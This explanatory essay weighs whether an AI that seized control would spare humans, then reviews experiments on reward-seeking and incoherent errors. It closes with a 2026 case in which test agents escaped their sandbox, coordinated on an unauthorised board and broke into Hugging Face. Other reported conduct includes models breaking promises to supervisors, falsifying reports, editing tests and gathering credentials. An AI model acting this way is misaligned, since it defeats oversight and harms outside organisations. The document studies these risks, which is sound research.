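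### Paying for survival

People might hope to trade their labor to the AI for sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

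However, this calculation compares trade only with leaving the other country alone, and ignores the option of taking its land. Suppose an AI could use the Earth's sunlight to produce goods it values at 100, while people using the same sunlight could sell it goods worth 1. The AI would gain more by taking the sunlight than by trading. Yudkowsky notes that trade did not save horses from the glue factory once cars replaced them, because their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay. Soares expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

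An AI might also spare humans in the hope of a reward from someone else. Greenblatt suggests that it might later meet aliens who care about humans and would reward it for having kept them alive. Christiano describes a stranger possibility, in which a civilisation that survived elsewhere simulates AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and rewards those that treat their makers kindly. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would have a slight reason to spare people.

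Soares finds some of these ideas confused, but he accepts that an AI might store records of human brains and sell them to aliens. He does not think people mean this when they ask whether an AI would leave them alone. The argument also depends on somebody in the universe caring enough about humans to pay for them, and nobody has evidence about that.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% if misaligned AI systems take over, and expects about half of the people alive at the time to die. He stresses that these figures are rough and the topic is very speculative. He counts a person as dead if an AI drastically changes them without their informed consent, but not if they agree to continue as a digital copy. He counts humanity as extinct only if the takeover causes everyone to die within 300 years.

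He expects many survivors mainly because keeping people alive would take very little of the AI's resources. He thinks it would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. An AI that planned to use the stars for billions of years would lose only the resources that moved out of reach during the delay, which he puts at well under a billionth of the total. Christiano estimated the share at between a billionth and a trillionth.

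Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI will have at least this slight motivation to preserve people, and about a 20% chance that a slight motivation will not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of nearly 70% that people survive the expansion because of slight concern. He raises this a little because the AI might care more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly. He then adds the other ways people could die:

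| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider loss of life |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A specific wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The figures in the last row assume that industrial expansion does not cause extinction. The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25% and brings the total expected share of people who die to about half.

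The result depends heavily on the 85% chance of slight concern. A reader who accepted the structure of the argument put that chance at no more than 10–15%. At 15%, the chance that slight concern exists and is enough falls from nearly 70% to 12%, and mass death becomes the likely outcome. The reader thought that if developers had made an AI care about people in the right way, it would probably not have taken over at all. Greenblatt's estimate is therefore mainly a judgement about the goals of AI systems that nobody has built.

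*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that a rushed superintelligence would kill everyone, but does not claim certainty. Christiano, whose views are closer to Greenblatt's, estimated in a comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

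### What it means to care slightly

The two sides disagree partly about what an AI that cared slightly about people would do. Greenblatt thinks it would use a small share of its resources to keep them alive. One of his critics replied that a slight preference need not lead it to use any. For example, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents would buy only peaches, unless they wanted variety, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

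The choice between shares and absolute amounts matters because a billionth of everything an AI could reach is still enormous. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, cites an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. A delay that put a billionth of them out of reach would lose the AI four galaxies. Suppose the AI values every galaxy equally and values human survival as much as one galaxy. It does care about people, but it would let them die to avoid the delay.

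The answer changes if each extra galaxy is worth less to the AI than the one before. Suppose its satisfaction grows with the natural logarithm of its resources. Doubling those resources then adds 0.69 to its satisfaction, while losing a billionth of them subtracts about 0.000000001. If sparing people took that billionth, the AI would spare them even if it cared about their survival only a hundred-millionth as much as about doubling its resources.

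Greenblatt replied that his argument does not rely on such diminishing returns. He uses "slight concern" to mean a willingness to make small sacrifices in the decisions an AI actually faces. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the people who happened to be using some of it. But many humans are not like this, and he thinks even people who mostly judge acts by their total benefits would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

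In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes the relevant attitude as giving some weight to other agents' preferences for their own sake. On this view, if aliens do not want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them. An AI with this attitude might spare humans even if it thought their atoms could be put to better use. Christiano thinks such concern is common among humans, even towards agents too weak to offer anything in return. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more on protecting the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist.

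Soares replies that weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted. Most people who want to preserve nature might still remove some of its horrors if they could. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the examples of parasites and of mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly change them to suit its other preferences. Soares counts replacing people with an improved imitation as killing them.

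The supplement also distinguishes an AI that has all human values but gives them little weight from one that has only some of those values. The first might set aside a small, pleasant place for people, while the second might devote just as many resources to something terrible. For example, it could grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction, or it could decide that all animals count almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

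This objection is strong if the AI cares about a general quality, such as happiness or human-like life, because it could find better ways to produce that quality than preserving actual people. It is weaker if the AI respects what people want for themselves, since most people would refuse to let it change them. But an AI could still interpret their wishes badly, and no one has shown which kind of concern training would produce in a superintelligent system.

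### When slight concern is not enough

Even an AI willing to give up a small share of its resources to spare humans might have to give up much more. Greenblatt gives impatience as one reason. If an AI valued results 5% less for each year of waiting, a month's delay to spare people would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by about 0.4%, or roughly 4 million times a billionth. A longer planning horizon therefore reduces what an AI loses by sparing people, although elsewhere in the argument it gives an agent more reason to gather power. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also have less to gain from a slow takeover and might prefer a deal with humans.

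Competition could also increase what an AI would give up by sparing humans. Suppose two AI systems control equal amounts of industry, which doubles every month, and one pauses for a month to move people to safety. Its rival doubles in that time, so the first system's share falls from half to a third. If both paused, neither would lose any share. Christiano thinks such conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would leave little time for such conflict.

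An AI might also neglect a very small priority. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely do a good job of fulfilling minor wishes that take few resources and have little to do with their main work. He considers such neglect plausible but unlikely for an AI running a huge industrial expansion.

### Why more capability cuts both ways

Humans pose the greatest threat to an AI that is only slightly stronger than they are. People could launch missiles, sabotage its equipment or build a competing AI, so releasing a deadly virus might be its surest way to win. Christiano therefore expects weaker systems to kill more people, either because they carry out threats or because they cannot otherwise make themselves safe. Greenblatt agrees, but adds that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a time. Mass killing could also provoke a stronger response than quietly building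 up power.

A far more capable AI could protect itself from humans without killing anyone. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. It could also build shelters faster and interrupt its expansion for less time.

But greater capability also lets an AI use more of the Earth and depend less on people. A weak system may need human workers, power stations and factories. A stronger one can replace them and turn the land, oceans and atmosphere to other purposes, which could easily make the Earth uninhabitable for people. If the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity, it also loses more by sparing people as its reach grows. For example, sparing people might delay it enough to lose a billionth of the galaxies it could otherwise reach.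 If it valued human survival as much as one galaxy and expected to reach a million, it would accept the delay, because it would lose only a thousandth of a galaxy. If it could reach 4 billion, it would refuse, because it would lose four.

Better planning therefore makes an AI less likely to harm people out of fear, but may make it more likely to harm them through its use of the Earth. The net effect depends on what the AI values and whether it has rivals. An AI that cared even slightly about people, in Greenblatt's sense, would be safest when it was patient and so far ahead that nobody could threaten it. A completely indifferent AI would become more dangerous as it grew stronger, because the remaining obstacles to using everything would disappear.

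### Survival without power

People might live on but never regain control of their future. Cappelen and colleagues imagine AI systems that seize the Earth and leave humans in something like a wildlife refuge, or that run the world's governments but otherwise let people live as they choose. They count humanity as surviving a loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but people still direct their own lives. They don't count it as surviving a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices.

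Nesov thinks permanent disempowerment is a likely result if companies continue on their present course and soon build AI that can develop technology without human help. He expects people could live very well on the small share of resources they received. Humans treat farm animals badly because they profit from processes that cause suffering, but a mature superintelligence would have no such use for humans. Once it had decided to keep them alive, it could provide for them well with few extra resources.

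Nesov's argument requires the AI to care at least a little about humanity. He hopes that training on human writing would be enough to make it see humanity as most people might see a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they would not want to wipe out if preserving it were safe and took few resources. One commenter called this balance fragile, because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less, and it would share real power with them if it valued them slightly more.

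The AI might also preserve humanity without sparing anyone alive at the time of the takeover. Nesov acknowledges that a sufficiently stingy system could kill everyone and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He would count this as a future for humanity.

How much people would lose if they were permanently disempowered depends on what they hope for. Nesov thinks they would lose almost all of the 4 billion galaxies, along with the chance for their descendants to become as capable as the strongest AI systems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also calls life in a terrarium a tragedy on a cosmic scale, though it describes even that outcome as unlikely. Shulman points out that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He therefore thinks it misleading to describe both extinction and permanent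 disempowerment as humanity's death.

### What history can show

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tries to turn historical comparisons into starting estimates. For example, he collects evidence on the share of other species that die out when a much more capable one appears, such as the extinction of large animals soon after humans arrived. His figures range from 0 to 67%. Their weighted average is 6.7%, but a geometric mean, which is less affected by the largest values, is 0.5%.

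He also compares AI with asteroids, earlier inventions, faulty products, governments and companies. Different ways of combining these comparisons give a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AI causes human extinction by 2070, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The expected share of humanity's current resources that AI would control ranges from 5% to 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%. Loss of control therefore looks much more likely than extinction. These figures do not assume that AI has already taken over, so they cannot be compared directly with Greenblatt's 25%.

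Extinct species are a worrying comparison because people often wiped them out without meaning to. But humans also give up resources to protect some animals, and Nesov notes that the species now in danger tend to be the ones that take a lot of resources to preserve. Horses support both sides of the argument, since their numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, but many of those that remain are alive because people like them. Soares takes this as evidence that once a species is no longer useful, its survival depends on being liked.

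The history of conquest shows that being able to work does not guarantee a weaker group's safety. European settlers often gained more by taking land from Native Americans than by trading with them. Colonial powers fought one another constantly while they expanded, so rivalry among AI systems might not save humans either. But human conquerors often needed local labour and could rarely replace everything a conquered people did, which gave them reasons to hold back that an advanced AI might lack.

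Greenblatt says he was moderately persuaded by a more encouraging argument based on coups, which typically kill a much smaller share of a country's people than one might expect an AI takeover to kill. A critic replied that people who seize a government usually want a population to rule, while an AI would not need one. Greenblatt answered that rulers of countries whose wealth comes mostly from minerals need very few citizens. His answer weakens the objection, but those rulers still depend on human soldiers and officials.

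Powerful species also often coexist with weaker ones. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, and they mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Better technology could make jellyfish easier to avoid as well as easier to kill, so greater capability does not by itself lead to extermination. But humans leave plankton alone mainly because they have little use for most of the ocean. An AI could ignore people in the same way only if it had as little use for the land, water and sunlight people need to survive.

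## Experiments on capability, training and harmful behaviour

An AI system's training determines whether it would spare people, or choose a safe plan over a slightly better dangerous one. Researchers can't yet test this on a superintelligent system, but they can make existing language models more capable or train them for longer, and see whether their behaviour gets worse.

### What a fair test needs

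A fair test would compare systems whose only important difference is planning capability. They would have the same objective and the same training for good conduct. The experimenter could let one system consider more options, plan further ahead or use more tools, then measure how much harm each system did in the same situations. Repeating the training from several random starting points would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

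It is hard to separate the effect of better planning from the effect of training in language models, because developers often make them more capable by training them further, which also changes what they have been rewarded for. A model that spends months learning to pass coding tests will plan better afterwards, but it will also have practised satisfying whatever scores the tests. If it then cheats more often, either change could be the reason.

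An experimenter could separate the effects of capability and training by taking a weaker and a stronger model and training one copy of each with accurate scoring and another with scoring that is easy to fool. If the stronger model did more harm under both kinds of scoring, capability would matter even without that flaw in the training. If it did more harm only when the scoring was easy to fool, capability would be making an existing flaw worse, as the weak reading predicts. If the harm depended on the scoring but not on the model's strength, capability would not explain the harm.

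The experimenter should also count attempts and successes separately. Suppose two systems each try a harmful shortcut in 10% of their tasks, and the weaker one succeeds in 10% of its attempts while the stronger one succeeds in 80%. The weaker system then causes harm in 1% of its tasks and the stronger one in 8%, although the stronger system is no more inclined to do harm. A stronger system may also be better at noticing that it is being tested, which could make it look safer than it is.

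The 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues partly met this standard. They enlarged the networks while keeping each faulty reward fixed, but their agents had no training for good conduct. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) is further from the standard. It looks for signs of instrumental goals in models trained by reinforcement learning and in models trained on human feedback. The two groups can differ in how well they plan, what their training rewarded and how much they practised refusing harmful requests, so a gap in their results could come from any of these. Training on human feedback usually involves reinforcement learning too, so the comparison is partly between two sources of reward.

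### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a capable system does damage by pursuing the wrong goal, its errors should point the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0% if the model makes the same error every time.

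For example, take a question with four options, of which A is correct. Write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, and measure the error as the squared distance from the correct answer:

| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Each option equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
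| A 70% of the time, each other option 10% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

The most accurate model here is also the most incoherent, because incoherence is a share of the error rather than an amount. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a KL-divergence version of the formula but found similar patterns with squared errors.

Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included answering questions about science, general knowledge and how an advanced AI should behave, and fixing bugs in real software. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

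Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared each model's longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or software bug. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often. But when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Unusual length may therefore be a sign of incoherence rather than its cause.

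In the Qwen3 family, tested up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, because bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues saw a clearer pattern when they trained their own networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The networks seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

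A survey gave a similar result. One group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group thought were more intelligent. The survey is much weaker evidence because it measures people's impressions.

### What inconsistent errors leave open

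These results count against the idea of a planner that steadily pursues the wrong goal. To take over, a system would need to choose steps that build on one another over a long period, and random errors rarely add up in that way. In the models that Hägele and colleagues tested, errors looked less like the pursuit of a goal as tasks got longer, whereas MIRI argues that skill at long tasks comes with the stubborn pursuit of a goal. Hägele and colleagues infer that future systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

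However, Hägele and colleagues used tasks with known right answers, and they believed that the models' training objectives matched those answers well. The argument about incomplete objectives concerns cases where the objective doesn't match what people intended. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this by dividing bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what people intended. They worry that the second part would dominate as models improved.

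For instance, suppose a weak model's bias consists of 2 from poor learning and 1 from a flawed objective, and its variance is 16. Its error is 3² + 16 = 25, and 64% of that is variance. A stronger model might remove the bias from poor learning and cut the variance to 0.25. Its error would be 1² + 0.25 = 1.25, but 80% of that would come from consistently pursuing the flawed objective.

The measure can also make rare but well-organised harm look incoherent. Suppose a model should never attack a computer network but does so in a fraction p of its runs. The bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is 1 − p. A model that carried out the same skilful attack in one run out of ten would have an incoherence of 90%, even if every step of each attack served a single goal. Inconsistency between runs therefore doesn't show that a model is disorganised within a run. Over ten runs, this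 model would have a 65% chance of attacking at least once.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next by some rule, and only a vanishingly small share of possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. But this is another counting argument, and developers work hard to make models pursue the tasks they are given.

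Some ways of improving a planner would also reduce its incoherence. Hägele and colleagues used 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and found that averaging several answers divided the variance by the number averaged and left the bias unchanged. In the table's second row, averaging three answers would cut the variance from 0.75 to 0.25 and the incoherence from 50% to 25%. An agent usually can't undo its actions and average the results, but it might get some of the same benefit by comparing several draft plans before it acts.

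As a test of the claim about planning, the study varies capability well, comparing models of several sizes from one family against the same right answers. But nearly all the errors it counts are wrong answers and failed repairs, not harm to anyone. For the open-ended questions about AI behaviour, it measures only how much the answers vary, because bias can't be calculated without a right answer.

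### Models from successive stages of one training run

Another approach is to follow a single model through its training. Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that can be scored automatically, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. The scoring process is called the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such training leads a model to pursue high scores from the grader at the expense of its users or developers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its actions.

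Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A simulated boat that learned to spin in circles for reward was hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because the grader would probably catch it is seeking reward, even though it behaves exactly as intended.

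Ordinary tests can't distinguish this careful cheat from an honest model, since both do the right thing as long as the grader rewards it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy wrote in the style it believed the grader rewarded, the model was putting the grader's preferences before its users'.

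The design depended on a conflict between the grader's preference and the users'. In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and the models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A model that followed the grader's preference might therefore have been trying to please its users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please. It did worst with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

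They then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint on different sets of documents. They tried three neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against one another. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. This growth was clear in two of the four main tests, but results were mixed in the other two. The models' preferences changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

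Højmark and colleagues also ran a test in which dishonesty was useful. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

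| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would fail it if the tests did not pass, so it made the promise and broke it without telling anyone. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive to beliefs about the grader in a second test that gave it a reason to falsify reports to a regulator.

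This study meets some of the conditions for a fair test. The checkpoints come from one model, none of them had safety training, and a broken promise is closer to harm than a wrong answer. But reinforcement learning made the model more capable while also giving it more practice with graders. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints followed the grader more because they absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither adequately explained the change. This finding makes the measurement less likely to be misleading, but it can't show whether greater skill or further practice made the model seek reward.

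The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the invented documents may not have worked as well on this model. Højmark and colleagues had warned that their method needed much adjustment and that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

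### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI systems and took part in the o3 experiments, has since tried to explain why a trait spreads during training. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) notes that tests of today's models cannot show how future models will behave, which its researchers want to know. Its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

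A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed in each training environment either by using a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. The model chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to its weight. The local trick starts with a weight of 0.01 and the grader strategy with a weight of 0.000001. A strategy's weight grows tenfold with every 100 rounds of training in environments where it works, and the developers can run 1,000 rounds.

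| Number of environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of each local trick | Final weight of the grader strategy | Chance of using the grader strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

The grader strategy gains from every round, while each local trick gains only from rounds in its own environment. If the grader strategy started out 100,000 times rarer than the local tricks, it would need more than ten environments to overtake them. Real training is more complicated, partly because a model gets little practice at a strategy it rarely tries.

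*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis based on a toy model, found a similar trade-off. However unlikely a model was to reason about reward at the start, that reasoning could dominate by the end if its training was varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability required multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

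Developers already use reinforcement learning at large scale and on many kinds of task. The AI company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its model made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks at tasks including software engineering, mathematics and web search. The model's capabilities kept improving as Reflection used more computing power for this training, with no sign of levelling off. This gives developers a reason to do more of it.

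The same calculation applies to good general strategies. Working out what the user wants and doing it would also earn reward in every environment where the grader rewarded that. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. If that happened in 2% of tasks, for example, the advantage would come from 20 of the 1,000 rounds. Varied training therefore favours strategies that generalise, and the accuracy of the graders helps determine which of them it favours most.

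Once a model has learned reward-seeking, training it on more situations may not remove the behaviour, because a model that correctly predicts how its graders will judge it loses no reward in any of them.

### Separating capability from what training rewards

Among copies of o3 that believed the grader rewarded honesty, the rate of broken promises fell from 24% at the earlier checkpoint to 9% at the late one. If greater capability simply made o3 more willing to break promises, that rate should have risen. The late model was better at doing what it thought would earn reward, which could make it more or less honest. The result fits an effect of what training rewards better than a general effect of capability.

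Capability probably matters too, because a model can't aim to satisfy a grader it has no information about. Højmark and colleagues expect models with a better understanding of their own situation to discover reward-seeking more easily, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning. In the table of local tricks, this would correspond to a higher starting weight for the grader strategy. Their study does not vary this understanding separately, so the prediction remains untested.

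Other experiments start with one model and change mainly what its training rewards. Redwood Research trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues measured how much beliefs about the grader affected one choice of coding style. After the training, the effect had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents the researchers used for this measurement never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than one way to cheat.

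Cheating can also lead to other kinds of misconduct. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tracked reward hacking in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model during reinforcement learning, along with bad behaviour on separate tests. The model was small, so this kind of misconduct does not require an especially capable planner.

Reinforcement learning can also improve behaviour. OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, and found improvements across several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated this with gpt-oss-20b, using 100 training steps with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, or 51,200 attempts in total. The model behaved better in areas the training had not covered, and it was harder to corrupt by telling it to play a harmful character. The gains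 were much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien attribute this to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

This result makes it hard to blame reinforcement learning itself for the changes in o3. Training on feedback can also change a model's values in a direction that is predictable from the training data. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters. Its safety-related values grew stronger when it learned from example answers, then weaker when it learned from comparisons between answers. The researchers used the dataset alone to predict which values would change most in the second stage, with a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering.

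None of these experiments tests both weaker and stronger models under both accurate and easily fooled scoring. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) makes the best-matched comparison, between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1. Both have 32 billion parameters and share the same starting model and the same training data at every stage, but OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Statements that it might be in a test appeared about twice as often in its output as in OLMo 3's.

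This measures awareness of tests, not harm, and the extra weeks of training again gave the model both more skill and more practice at earning reward. Test awareness also makes it harder to measure harm by comparing such a pair. Research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that models score better on safety tests when they say they are being tested. The more heavily trained model could therefore look safer than the other even if it behaved worse in real use.

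## How the models of 2026 behaved as they grew more capable

The controlled experiments mostly measured coding choices, broken promises and wrong answers, which harmed nobody. In 2026, several AI models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. These cases are closer to the harm people worry about, but they are harder to interpret because the models differed in their training and safeguards as well as their planning ability.

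### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. Some agents got out of their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine what the agents had done and written.

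In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

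The agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, in a chain of events that began with tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

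Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them spent the following days looking for ways to fool this check, and many hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully from the start, and the attack did not raise their scores.

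Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack at its busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons, including these:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
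| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents acted mainly to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30% mainly to find solutions or records.

These figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the sorting, had taken part in the attack, and the investigators did not check its work in detail. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading. OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions and a period of less than three weeks, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model involved or study how its training had produced this behaviour. Still, the motive fits what the agents did, since most of their messages before they turned to Hugging Face were about ways to trick the scorer.

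### Why the agents went so far

The break-in is the closest real case to Russell's cancer-cure example, in which an AI given a narrow task uses harmful means that nobody requested. But the agents had been told to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, so they had not misread a vague instruction. One reasoned that it should continue anyway, because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. This evidence weakens Thorstad's suggestion that advanced systems will avoid crude errors because they understand what people mean.

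Some agents held back. One refused to join after recognising the activity as malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email a real researcher to request access to some data, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). The third agent objected only to this tactic, and had itself found the login details that helped to start the attack.

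The agents also behaved partly as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Two thirds of the agents in the sample showed an interest in infrastructure or login details that might be useful later. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and acquired access and information for the group.

Self-preservation was much weaker. Agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets, or thought they had already spoiled their chances, volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, because the results would help others. One agent gave up a very large remaining budget after other agents pressed it to. Omohundro's chess robot protects itself because nothing else will play chess in its place. An agent surrounded by copies with the same kind of task has less reason to protect itself, and these agents seem to have cared about the copies' success as well as their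 own.

The test conditions pushed the agents towards cheating. No permitted plan could succeed at an impossible task, so the alignment tax equalled the best cheat's chance of working. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages began because it had trained agents to work together on other tasks.

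OpenAI says the agents responsible for most of the activity had used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and that some agents chose riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. This is what we would expect if more planning widens the search for strategies, since the model itself stayed the same. However, agents with solvable tasks could finish early, while those with impossible ones kept going and had more time to find the message board. Longer reasoning may therefore have partly resulted from the situation that led to the attack.

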